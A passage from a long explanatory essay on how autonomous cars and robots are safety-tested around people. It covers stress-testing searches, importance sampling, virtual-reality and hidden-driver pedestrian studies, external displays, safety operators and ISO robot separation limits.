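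If the bonus R were zero and the third sequence were the only one that led to a collision, the safe crossing would score higher and the program would learn to keep the woman safe. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a program rewarded for likely actions may take only those and never reach a failure. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising situations and explores further from them. It found failures in scenarios where other learning methods could not, even without being given the distance between car and pedestrian.

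Adaptive stress testing does not need access to the machine's code. If the simulator's internal state is hidden, the testing program can choose the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator, and engineers can replay a failure by reusing the same seeds. Lee and colleagues describe a version that runs two simulators in parallel and looks for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not. This is useful for testing software updates because it can reveal faults that the previous release did not have.

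### What the search found at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. In one of three scenarios, it found a useful failure almost at once. A pedestrian who started four metres from the middle of the car's lane kept walking, and the car hit them because its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The remedy was to make the software also consider people beyond the kerb.

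In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for both collisions and say that neither shows the car's designer what to improve.

The researchers also compared two search algorithms. They report that one based on a neural network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as one that builds a tree of possible actions, but their figures support this in only two of the three scenarios. In the scenario with the useful failure, the neural network took 800,000 steps and the tree search 1.85 million. The tree search figure is its average multiplied by 100 to represent repeated runs, so a single run found that failure in about 18,500 steps on average. The neural network may therefore be slower at finding simple failures.

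### People who behave as nobody would

Searches can return failures caused by the simulated road users rather than the system under test, and a pedestrian walking into a car is an extreme example. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for 25 failures with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from searches with scripted vehicles. The scripted vehicles were to blame for all 1,109 simulated accidents in one set and for 151 of 192 in another.

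A developer who treats such accidents as faults may make the car worse. When researchers adjusted a car to pedestrians scripted to dash out or freeze, it braked too early and lost time.

The probability term in adaptive stress testing is meant to prevent this, but it depends on an accurate model of how people move. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians hold their course on average, with random deviations that do not depend on where the car is, so veering towards a car is as likely as veering away from it. A model in which people avoid cars would have made those two collisions much less probable, and the search might have found something more useful.

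Corso and colleagues tried two other remedies. In an experiment with one pedestrian, they counted a collision only if the car had broken Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules about safe distances and proper responses. Every collision the search then returned included improper driving, usually for more than a quarter of the time. In an experiment with two pedestrians, they rewarded the search for finding failures that differed from those it had already found. Of the 25 failures it returned, pedestrians caused 15, the car braked too little for a pedestrian in four, and the second car came too close to the first in six.

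Variety matters because a long list of failures may contain few distinct ones. Li and colleagues cite a search that produced 52 accidents, only four of them distinct. The rest differed only in objects that did not affect what the car should do.

To keep behaviour plausible, Wang, Dogar and colleagues let their human-like pedestrian model determine it and searched only for the most dangerous timing, with 60 attempts per individual. This is the most reliable way to exclude absurd behaviour, but the search cannot find any behaviour that the model leaves out.

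All these remedies can remove failures worth finding. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that their rules classify driving as improper only when a collision is already imminent. A car that drives too fast past a school before any child is in view would pass, although NHTSA is examining whether the car in the Santa Monica collision showed enough caution of this kind. Li and colleagues would test cars under conditions in which everyone else obeys the traffic rules. By that standard, the death in Tempe might not count against Uber's software, because the woman was crossing outside a crosswalk. People cross this way every day, so a filter for plausible behaviour should be based on what people do, even when it breaks the rules.

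The definition of failure can also make a search miss faults. The simulator that Lee and colleagues describe stops as soon as a failure occurs. If failure means contact with a person, the tester could never find out that a car drives on with someone underneath it, as Cruise's taxi did in San Francisco. To find that fault, the tester has to start with a collision, however improbable, and define failure as the car moving off afterwards.

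### Estimating how often failures would happen

Regulators and developers also want to know how frequent failures are. Importance sampling answers this by drawing human behaviour from an artificial distribution, q, in which dangerous actions are common, and then correcting for the difference from the natural distribution, p. For N runs, the estimator is:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over all runs of wᵢ × Iᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

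Here xᵢ is the human behaviour in run i, and Iᵢ is 1 if the machine failed and 0 if it did not. The weight wᵢ is small if the tester made that behaviour much more common than it is in real life.

If a failure has a natural probability of one in a million and the tester samples it once in a hundred runs, its weight is 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001. In 100,000 runs, the tester can expect 1,000 failures. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 100,000 gives the natural probability of one in a million.

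| | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure per run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Runs | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Relative error | 3.2% | 3.1% |

This reduces the work by a factor of 10,000, from 32 years to 28 hours. But it assumes that every failure has the same weight, which requires the tester to make every kind of failure more frequent by the same factor. The tester cannot do this exactly without already knowing all the failures.

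Suppose instead that 90% of the natural failure rate comes from people who misjudge a gap and 10% from people who trip. The tester has made misjudged gaps frequent but left tripping at its natural frequency of one in ten million. In 100,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that nobody is hurt by tripping. The estimate is then about 10% too low, and the tester cannot see the error in the results. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single failure caused by tripping has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about eleven times the true rate. The method is still unbiased, because the average over many repetitions is correct, but a developer usually runs the experiment once.

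A related method, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones. If one encounter in 100 brings the car within three metres of a person, one in 100 of those brings it within one metre, and one in 100 of those ends in a collision, then one encounter in a million ends in a collision. The tester can estimate each fraction separately, starting new runs from the closest encounters of the previous stage.

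### Feng and colleagues' accelerated test

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), the best-known use of importance sampling for driverless cars, Feng, Sun and colleagues from the University of Michigan and Tsinghua University used driving data to model how road users naturally behave. They trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous moves at well-chosen moments.

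Such training is slow because a road user's decisions rarely affect whether there is a crash, so the learning program gets very little useful feedback. The researchers therefore removed the uneventful stretches from the training data. According to Mcity, the university's test centre for automated vehicles, they kept only moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. They called the method "dense" learning because the remaining data contain far more information per second.

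Feng and colleagues tested a real car running the Autoware driving system on motorway and urban test tracks, and used augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic. They reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as testing in natural traffic, "without loss of unbiasedness".

That claim is about the natural behaviour in their model. If the model makes a certain move ten times too rare, the move's weight and the estimated rate of the failures it causes are both ten times too small. More runs reduce the random error but do not reduce this one. The dangerous road users were vehicles, so the speed-up may not extend to pedestrians, whose natural behaviour is harder to model.

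Li and colleagues complained in 2025 that some studies publish failure rates without any statistical evidence that the rates apply to real traffic. Their example is the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving programs, which adds up failures in easy, hard and practically impossible tests without weighting them by how often each situation occurs on the road. The 2026 search with human-like pedestrians used a better model of people but did not produce a failure rate.

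Shuo Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that dense learning would also help to validate medical robots and aerospace systems. The method needs simulation, which is already common in robotics. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, reviewed 247 papers on robot testing and found that 43 of the 59 that dealt mainly with test environments used simulation. Dense learning also needs p, the probability of each human behaviour, which is harder to obtain. Testers can use years of traffic recordings to estimate how often drivers cut in, but few people have recorded how often patients let go of a care robot when they are halfway out of a chair.

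### Hazardous workers in simulated factories

A factory search does not need those probabilities if it can favour plausible behaviour in another way, such as by staying close to the job the worker is supposed to do. Tom Huck, Christoph Ledermann and Torsten Kröger at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology first tried searching for dangerous worker behaviour on a single robot cell in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (2020).

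*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) extended the idea to six simulated workplaces. People who had not worked on the method built a safety flaw into each one. The simulated worker had six ways of walking and six postures, which gave 36 possible actions. Each run consisted of eight actions lasting 0.2 seconds each, so there were about 2.8 trillion possible sequences, of which the search could try no more than 320. At each step, the program checked whether the worker's arm could reach the robot, including around a barrier. It received a reward if the worker touched a robot moving fast enough to exceed the force limit for the part of the body involved.

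The researchers compared a tree search with random movement, using ten searches of each kind per workplace.

| Flaw in the workplace | Average runs, tree search | Average runs, random | Searches that missed it (tree / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed opening too close to the robot's path | 16 | 37 | 0 / 0 |
| Safety mat too narrow, so a worker can walk round it | 132 | 203 | 1 / 4 |
| Reduced speed safe for arms but not for the head | 83 | 116 | 0 / 1 |
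| Robot still moving when a worker comes through the light curtain | 15 | 29 | 0 / 0 |
| Worker stops one robot and reaches towards the other | 69 | 174 | 0 / 2 |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 25 | 71 | 0 / 0 |

Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, because results varied widely between searches. But the tree search was faster in all six workplaces and missed the flaw once in 60 searches, compared with seven times for random movement. The one time it missed, it found a collision just below the force limit and kept returning to it instead of searching for a worse one. Huck and colleagues say the method is not yet suitable for workplaces with several hazards, which most real ones have.

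Their next study used the worker's job to narrow the search. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021), a worker fetches parts for a robot arm while a mobile robot carries finished ones away. The job has six steps chosen from four actions: walk to the other station, pick up, wait and put down. This gives 4,096 sequences, and the search had three phases:

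1. Discard impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking one up. This left 266.
2. Simulate the rest at normal walking speed, starting with those closest to the correct procedure. The researchers measured closeness by the number of mistakes, where a mistake is an added, omitted, replaced or swapped step.
3. Take the riskiest sequences and adjust the worker's speed and where the worker puts the part, to see whether the risk rises further.

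With 500 runs, the guided search found 34 hazardous sequences on average, compared with 26.7 for a random search of the same 266 sequences. With 300 runs, it found 16.9 and the random search found 17.2. With so few runs, it could try only 180 of the 266 sequences even once, and had few runs left for the third phase. However, the hazardous sequences it found were closer to normal work, with 2.6 mistakes on average instead of 3.0, so they were probably more likely to happen. Nobody knows how many hazardous sequences there were, because the researchers did not have the computing time to try everything.

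Both studies used planted flaws, so they show that a search can find known kinds of hazard, but not how many it would find that an experienced safety engineer had missed. The simulated worker cannot be startled or jump back, and in the second study the worker's path between stations is fixed.

Counting mistakes works wherever people follow a routine. A resident being helped out of a chair may skip or reverse steps, for instance by sitting down again halfway. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot has no correct procedure to follow, so a search for pedestrian behaviour that makes the robot fail needs a model of how people normally move.

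### Whether passing the hardest tests is enough

Searches concentrate on difficult encounters. Li and colleagues argue that developers cannot infer from an automated vehicle's success in these that it will also manage easier ones, and they tested this claim.

The study used situations in which one test is harder than another by definition. The car under test has to merge or cross while another vehicle approaches at the speed limit, and a stationary vehicle blocks the road further on. If the approaching vehicle starts 60 metres away instead of 50, every manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe, so the test is easier. A car that passes at 50 metres and crashes at 60 shows that passing a harder test does not guarantee passing an easier one.

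Five of the eight open driving programs they tested behaved inconsistently in this way. Each of the five crashed in some tests that were easier than ones it had passed. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases, depending on the program and the manoeuvre. One program, Apollo, also waited needlessly in 12.7% of its merging tests. A single counterexample refutes a general rule, so the argument is correct for these programs.

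Searching for failures is still useful. A failure found in a hard test is real, and Huck and his co-authors say that their method cannot guarantee safety. In Li and colleagues' own results, the programs failed far more often near the point where going stops being safe, in up to 71.5% of cases for one manoeuvre. A tester with a small budget would therefore still find most failures there.

Easy encounters are much more common on the road than hard ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 encounters, one is hard and 100 are easier, and the machine fails in 60% of hard encounters and 4% of easier ones. On average, the easier encounters would cause four failures and the hard one 0.6. A developer who tested only the hard encounter would miss the ones that cause most of the failures.

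Importance sampling can miss failures in easy encounters, even though it does not assume that a system that passes hard tests will pass easy ones. If the tester makes only difficult behaviour frequent, a crash in an easy encounter will probably not appear in the sample, and will distort the estimate if it does.

Li and colleagues also found that the result can depend on where a test starts. When a test began at 27.5 metres per second, Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop than it did from the same speed after slowing from 30. Seven of the eight programs braked inconsistently, and all eight accelerated inconsistently. A tester who saves time by starting each simulation just before the dangerous moment may therefore get the wrong answer.

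The researchers recommend designing driving programs to be consistent in both respects. This consistency makes sense when braking for a stationary obstacle, but in other situations a car should behave differently depending on what it has seen. For example, a car that has seen a child disappear behind a parked SUV should drive more slowly than one that reaches the same spot without having seen her.

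All these tests involved only vehicles, and the researchers could say which test was harder because the other vehicles did not react to the car. When a pedestrian reacts, moving her starting point also changes what she does, and a longer gap may make her more likely to step out. The finding is therefore a good reason to doubt the same inference for pedestrians, but the researchers' method of ranking tests would need changes to work in pedestrian tests.

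A simpler precaution is to reserve some of the runs for encounters sampled at their natural frequency. If 10,000 of the 100,000 runs are ordinary ones, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing any failure that occurs in three of every 10,000 ordinary encounters. If the tester calculates the weights from the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 10, and the relative error in the earlier example rises only from 3.1% to about 3.3%. The tests would still probably miss rarer failures in easy encounters.

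## Testing with real people and with dummies

Simulated people do only what their designers allowed for, so testers also need to observe real people. But testers may not put anyone in real danger to find out how a dangerous encounter ends. Every physical test must therefore replace the person with an imperfect stand-in, such as a dummy, or reduce the danger.

| Method | Who meets the machine | Worst likely outcome | What testers measure |
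|---|---|---|---|
| Test-track dummy | A figure that does not react | A broken dummy | Detection, braking, impact speed |
| Virtual reality | A volunteer in a headset | Nausea | Where people look, how long they wait, when they step out |
| Staged encounter | A volunteer in front of a real machine | A slow collision, if every safeguard fails | The actions of both sides |
| Hidden driver | A passer-by who knows nothing of the test | An ordinary traffic accident | Reactions to a car that looks empty |
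| Public trial | Anyone | An accident that the safety operator does not prevent | Errors, interventions, collisions |

### Dummies on a test track

In a track test, a low motorised platform carries a soft dummy into the car's path, timed so that the car will hit the dummy unless it brakes. The tester records when the car detects the dummy, when it brakes and, if it hits the dummy, how fast it is going.

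Suppose a child-sized dummy appears 5 metres ahead of a car, which starts braking 0.2 seconds later at 7 metres per second squared. At 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo car in Santa Monica before it braked, the car hits the dummy at about 6.7 mph. At 13 mph, it stops 1.4 metres short. The result depends heavily on the speed the car chose before the dummy appeared. The test can examine that choice only if the car sets its own speed, and an empty track has no school, crossing guard or other children to make it slow down.

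Dummies are the only stand-ins for people that a real car can safely hit. A tester could place a dummy under a car with one leg raised, like the woman in San Francisco, and see whether the car drives off. The result means little unless the car's cameras, radar and laser scanners detect the dummy as they would a person. A dummy that reflects radar more strongly than a body does, for instance, will make the car seem better at detecting people than it is.

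The dummy also never hesitates or turns back in response to the car. A tester could steer the platform with a model of human behaviour, which would make the test closed-loop, but the dummy's reactions would be only as realistic as the model.

### The same crossing in a headset and on a street

In virtual reality, a volunteer wearing a headset stands at the edge of a simulated street and decides when to cross. A virtual car can hit the volunteer's virtual body without hurting anyone, so researchers can stage encounters that would be too dangerous on a real road.

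*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) notes that simulator studies of drivers meeting automated cars have mostly used cars with simple, pre-programmed behaviour that do not react to the driver. Such studies therefore measure only how people respond to the car.

The instructions given to participants also affect how they behave. The 32 participants in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) were told to cross as quickly as possible while avoiding collisions, and knew which of two cars was automated. Real pedestrians are not always in a hurry, and they face a greater risk of injury.

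In *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) tested whether pedestrians behave the same way in virtual reality as on a real road. They copied a crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain into the CARLA simulator, and 18 volunteers aged 24 to 62 took part. An automated car approached at 30 km/h and stopped for them, braking either gently (0.9 metres per second squared) or harder (1.8). In half of the crossings, a light band on the car turned from red to green to signal that it had detected the pedestrian.

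The table gives the statistical confidence, from one-sided tests, that each difference between the headset and the street was real.

| Difference | Gentle braking, light off | Harder braking, light off | Gentle braking, light on | Harder braking, light on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the car come closer before crossing in virtual reality | 99.8% | 99.3% | 88.0% | 77.6% |
| Felt less safe in virtual reality | 99.4% | 92.2% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
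| Looked at the car longer while crossing in virtual reality | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

When the light was off, people in the headset let the car come closer before they crossed. Because the car was braking, this meant they waited until it had slowed down more, so they were more cautious in the headset even though nothing there could hurt them. With the light on, the difference in when they crossed could be due to chance, but 18 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two settings.

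Unfamiliarity may explain some of the caution. Half the volunteers had never worn a headset, and the simulator showed only 15 to 20 images a second. People who use virtual reality every week might behave differently.

On the street, people crossed earlier when the vehicle braked gently without the light than when it braked harder with the light. In the headset that difference disappeared, and people reported feeling safer with harder braking and the light. They apparently gave more weight to the light in virtual reality than on the street, and less to the braking, so headset experiments may exaggerate a display's effect on pedestrians.

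### Volunteers in front of a real car

The street half of the Spanish experiment staged an encounter between a car and volunteers, and its precautions show how much danger such tests have to remove. Martín Serrano and colleagues could have run the car at a higher level of automation, but they kept a backup driver at the wheel and a second person in the back who could trigger an emergency stop. The car braked with a wide margin and stopped in every trial in which a volunteer was to cross.

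For the hidden-driver experiment in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), researchers closed an underground car park in Japan to the public and limited the car to 8 km/h. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 35 centimetres from that speed, but needs almost 14 metres from 50 km/h. A volunteer in the car park could misjudge the car badly and still be safe. Although the experiment is good evidence of what people understand about a car, it is therefore weak evidence of the risks they would take in traffic.

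*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) criticises an earlier experiment in which the pedestrian never crossed in front of the vehicle, which removed all risk. In its own trials, the backup driver sat behind a lowered sun visor so that volunteers would not respond to the driver's face.

Sometimes the safeguard replaces what a tester would want to examine. In *What Is the Gaze Behavior of Pedestrians in Interactions* (2020), pedestrians met a robotic wheelchair that followed set routes but could not respond to people. An experimenter secretly stopped it when necessary. This is a sound way to study where pedestrians look, which was the purpose, but it tests the experimenter's judgement of when to stop rather than the wheelchair's ability to stop itself.

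### Hidden drivers

Volunteers know that someone is watching them and that the researchers will try to keep them safe. To observe people who didn't know they were in a study, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Ghost Driver*, disguised a driver as an empty car seat. The costume was a wire frame under an ordinary seat cover, with see-through black fabric over the face, and the driver steered with the bottom of the wheel. The researchers also fitted the car with dummy sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car".

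The team drove the car on the Stanford campus on three days in early 2015. A coordinator watched for pedestrians and radioed their speed and direction to the driver, who tried to reach the crosswalk just as they did. The driver was cautious on the first day. On the second, he imitated a car with unreliable pedestrian detection by approaching faster, stopping later and briefly moving again as the pedestrian was about to cross.

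Cameras recorded 67 people, 18 of them at a traffic circle where the researchers mainly watched cyclists. Interviewers spoke to 30, of whom 24 had noticed there was no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on the second day. Others hesitated, slowed down or looked for a driver when the car moved off again.

Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that most pedestrians will behave normally in front of a driverless car, and that designers may not need special signals to replace a driver's gaze. The films support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests, because the team did not film the same car with a visible driver for comparison and the researchers had to judge for themselves what was normal. Students in Silicon Valley may also be unusually relaxed about such cars. One interviewee said they would have reacted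 very negatively to a human who drove like that, but forgave the car because the idea was interesting. People who meet driverless taxis every day may be less forgiving.

In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), each participant cycled past a car eight times. In half of the encounters, the driver was disguised as a car seat so that the seat looked empty. Participants learned only in the second session that the car might have no driver. This design let the researchers separate the effect of seeing an empty seat from the effect of expecting one.

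Passers-by in a hidden-driver study have not agreed to take part. The Stanford researchers filmed people first, then explained the study to those who stopped to talk, and published pictures only of people who consented. The university's research office approved this procedure. Involving people without asking them first is easier to justify when the car drives as a careful motorist would than when the driver deliberately moves off in front of someone, even if that driver is trained.

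A test with a hidden driver can't show how driving software performs, because a person is driving. Such tests are still useful even though real driverless machines now run in public. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) points out that commercial pavement robots operate outside researchers' control. Researchers can follow and film such a robot, but they can't make it stop late in one trial and early in another to compare people's reactions.

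### Displays that announce what a car will do

Observers of driverless cars have described a "halting problem", in which a car stops in the road and other people can't tell whether it is yielding to somebody (*Walking with Robots*, 2026). Many designers want to solve this with an external display, often called an eHMI (external human-machine interface), such as a light, a face or a written message.

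In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested three displays on a British road, using a car with a hidden driver. They recorded 520 pedestrians in over ten hours of video and collected 64 survey responses. A human face attracted more and longer glances than the other displays, and people liked it best. An abstract design was the least clear. Many pedestrians said they still relied on the car's movements to decide when to cross.

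Long glances have drawbacks as well as benefits if another car is coming. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, studied this with 45 people aged 20 to 28, who crossed two lanes of automated cars in virtual reality. The cars drove at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. Some had no display, some showed advice to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), and some showed what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving"). Each person crossed 18 times, with nine combinations of displays and cars that yielded in one lane but not the other.

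The researchers measured how long people waited and by how many seconds they cleared the path of a car in the near lane. A margin under 1.5 seconds counted as a serious conflict.

| Which cars had displays | Average wait | Average margin in the near lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s | 2.6 s |
| Near lane only | 7.6 to 8.9 s | 1.7 to 1.8 s |
| Far lane only | 9.1 to 9.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 s | 1.2 to 1.9 s |

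A display in one lane helped people decide sooner, but they crossed with less time to spare. With displays in both lanes, they waited longer than with no displays and still crossed with less time to spare. They evidently spent the extra time working out the messages.

The worst combination was a yielding car in the far lane showing "Walk" while cars without displays kept coming in the near lane. Ye and colleagues classified 24 of 45 cases as misled, compared with five of 45 when the far car showed "Braking". They counted pedestrians as misled if the time they spent looking at the near cars and the time they waited both fell below thresholds taken from trials without a far-lane display. Misled pedestrians were therefore not necessarily hit, and could include people who made a quick, correct decision. But the measure is related to danger, because misled pedestrians had about five times the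 odds of a serious conflict in the near lane, after allowing for other factors.

The size of these effects on a real street is uncertain. The researchers told participants to pay attention to information on the vehicles, an instruction that real pedestrians don't get, and the Spanish comparison suggests that displays have more influence in a headset. But the problem with "Walk" doesn't depend on the headset, because it is advice about the whole road from a car that controls only one lane. "Braking" describes only that car, so the pedestrian still has to check the others.

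Participants rated "Walk" and "Stop" as more useful and satisfying than the other messages, so a developer who chose a display based on people's preferences would have picked the display that misled more of them in that combination.

Drivers and cyclists also see a car's external display. In *eHMI for All* (2026), 40 participants encountered the same display as a pedestrian, as a driver and as a cyclist, in some cases with other people crossing their path. A developer who adds a display after testing the car without one needs to repeat the tests, because people may respond differently to the same braking.

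### What a safety operator changes

A public trial tests real software on real streets, around people who never volunteered. A safety operator prevents some collisions, so a trial without collisions may mean that the car drives well, that the operator intervenes well, or that neither met a difficult situation.

The operator can also affect how people outside behave. A pedestrian who sees someone in the driver's seat may look for eye contact and step out after getting it, although that person isn't driving. Rothenbücher and colleagues also worried that pedestrians would see someone in that seat reading or eating and assume that this person was in control. When the company removes the operator, pedestrians have different information even though the software is the same.

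Interventions by safety drivers can be a better source of information than collisions, but their number can mislead. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that as developers correct the dangerous behaviour that safety drivers notice and report, the behaviour that remains is increasingly the kind that drivers find hard to detect or deal with.

The earlier example of a machine that makes 90 slow errors and ten fast ones per million encounters shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the supervisor still catches 99% of the slow errors and none of the fast ones, and the developer now corrects 80 of the slow ones.

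| Per million encounters | Before the corrections | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| Harm with an operator | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Harm without an operator | 100 | 20 |

The 89% fall in interventions reflects a real improvement in the car, since removing the operator would now only double the harm instead of multiplying it by nine. But the fall makes the car look closer to ready than it is. The public is hardly safer during the trial, and the interventions don't include any of the fast errors, which cause nearly all the remaining harm.

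### Estimating what would have happened

Some interventions prevent a death and others prevent nothing. To tell them apart, developers use counterfactual analysis, which simulates the encounter as if the operator had done nothing:

1. They recreate the scene from the car's recordings, starting some seconds before the operator acted.
2. They check that the software in the simulator does what it did on the road up to that moment.
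3. They let the software continue, with simulated people who react to it.
4. They repeat this with small variations and record how often the car hits someone, and how fast.

If pᵢ is the share of runs in which intervention i would have ended in a collision, then:

estimated collisions without an operator = collisions that happened + sum of all pᵢ

Suppose a trial of 100,000 miles had no collisions and 50 interventions, and each intervention is simulated many times without the operator. In 40 cases the simulated car never hits anyone. In eight it hits someone in 10% of runs, and in two it hits someone in half of them. The estimate is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8 collisions. A company that reported only the zero collisions or only the 50 interventions would reveal little about how the car would perform without its operator.

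The estimate relies on the simulated people in the third step. If they avoid half of the collisions that real people would have suffered, the true figure is 3.6, and nothing in the trial would reveal the mistake. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash had a simple form of this weakness because they used fixed paths. Starting too late is another risk, since how some driving programs brake depends on what they were doing earlier.

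Developers also need to analyse near misses in which the operator did not intervene. An operator may fail to notice a danger even when the pedestrian escapes only by jumping back, so developers have to search the recordings for close encounters as well as takeovers.

### People who help the machine or have to move it

A remote assistant is easier to test than a pedestrian, because the test can run at the assistant's normal desk without endangering anybody. The tester shows the assistant recorded scenes with known right answers, then measures how long the assistant takes to answer and how often the answer is wrong. In a second test, the tester feeds wrong answers to the car in a simulator and measures how often the car acts on them.

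The assistant and the car can fail together because the assistant sees the street through the car's own cameras. If a parked lorry hides a child from those cameras, the assistant may give bad advice for the same reason that the car accepts it. Multiplying their separate error rates can therefore understate the risk. If assistants answer 1% of questions wrongly and the car rejects 90% of bad advice, multiplying gives one dangerous action per 1,000 answers, but the actual rate could be higher. The tester has to run the whole exchange on scenes with blocked views, and on known mistakes such as the one that sent a Waymo car past a stopped school bus.

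The assistants' workload needs a separate test. If each answer takes 30 seconds, Waymo's 70 or so assistants can handle about 140 questions a minute. If a power cut darkened every traffic light and all 3,000 cars asked for help at once, the last car would wait about 21 minutes. The real delay depends on how many cars ask and how long each question takes, and outsiders don't have those figures.

Untrained passers-by also help machines. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), two researchers secretly controlled a street robot that appeared unsure how to continue. One drove it and waved a flag to attract attention, while the other listened to passers-by over a video call and sent prepared replies to a screen inside the robot. When someone helped, the first researcher set the robot moving again. This tests whether people will help, but an unsupervised robot would also have to recognise that help.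 *Walking with Robots* reports that children discovered long ago that they could play with a robot's sensors, and such play may be hard for a robot to distinguish from help.

Police and fire crews may need to move or disable a machine while dealing with something more urgent. A realistic drill would put a driverless car across the entrance to a training building with artificial smoke. The tester measures how long the crew takes to realise that nobody is in the car, reach someone at the company, stop the car from moving and clear the way. The tester also records whether the car obeys hand signals, and whether it moves while a firefighter is leaning into it.

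A drill with crews who have just attended the company's course tests whether the course works. Bringing in crews from the next county who have never seen one of the cars tests whether such people can manage it, which is the harder requirement. Even if 20 of these crews all succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Before companies can test cars without a driver in California, they must file a plan that sets out what police and fire crews should do. A fire chief would want to know how quickly untrained crews can carry out those steps, but companies have published much less about that.

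### Combining the methods

No test may put a real person in real danger, so testers have to study a dangerous encounter in parts, using several methods. For a pedestrian who turns back in front of a car, they could film ordinary crossings to see how often people turn back, use virtual reality to see how participants move when the car is very close, and run a dummy along the same paths to see whether a real car stops. They can then vary the speeds and distances thousands of times in a simulator, and use a supervised public trial to check whether the easier encounters happen as predicted.

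Each connection between these tests is an assumption, and the one between the headset and the street is the hardest to check. Suppose that when a car brakes gently, an encounter safe enough to stage on a street, people step out half a second later in a headset than they do on the street. A tester who subtracts half a second from all the headset results, including those in which the car does not brake, is assuming that the same correction applies to dangerous encounters. The right correction there might be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction, and testers are not allowed to stage such an encounter with real people to find out. Recordings of near misses in real traffic can provide a partial check if enough of them show the pedestrian's movements clearly.

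Vasanthan and colleagues note that real-life tests of autonomous ships may be infeasible because of their complexity and cost, while a simulator can include failures without risk. Ships' officers already train in bridge simulators, so a simulated test is more familiar to them than a test in a headset is to a pedestrian.

Frail residents are the most important people to test a care robot with, but also the ones it would be worst to endanger. A healthy volunteer can imitate a resident who changes their mind halfway out of a chair and sits back down, but will catch himself if the robot lets go, which a frail resident might not do. The tester can use a weighted dummy for falls, volunteers for changes of mind, and residents only for sessions in which a carer has hold of them. Even a successful lift puts force on the resident's body, so the tester needs to measure that force separately.

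## Testing what happens when a robot touches a person

A robot that passes tools to a fitter or helps a resident out of a chair works within arm's reach of people. Unlike a driverless car, which should never touch a pedestrian, it is likely to make some contact and may even need to. Testers therefore need limits on how close the robot may come to people and how hard it may hit or press them.

Factories have the most detailed limits. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, offers two main protections for people who share a space with a moving robot. Either the robot stops before anyone can reach it, or it moves so gently that a collision should not hurt. The details come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 supplement that ISO merged into the main standard in 2025. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial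 Robotics*. The formula for the distance to keep between robot and person is now binding. The force limits are in an advisory annex, but the binding text refers to them and requires the company that installs a robot to measure collision forces.

The 2025 edition also does not treat any robot as inherently safe for contact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that only a particular use of a robot can now qualify as safe. The same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper but dangerous with a screwdriver.

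### Keeping a distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest gap between a person and a robot at which the robot can still stop in time. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* reproduces the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which adds six distances:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake steadily to a stop. These times and the sensor margins are invented.

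| Term | What it stands for | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
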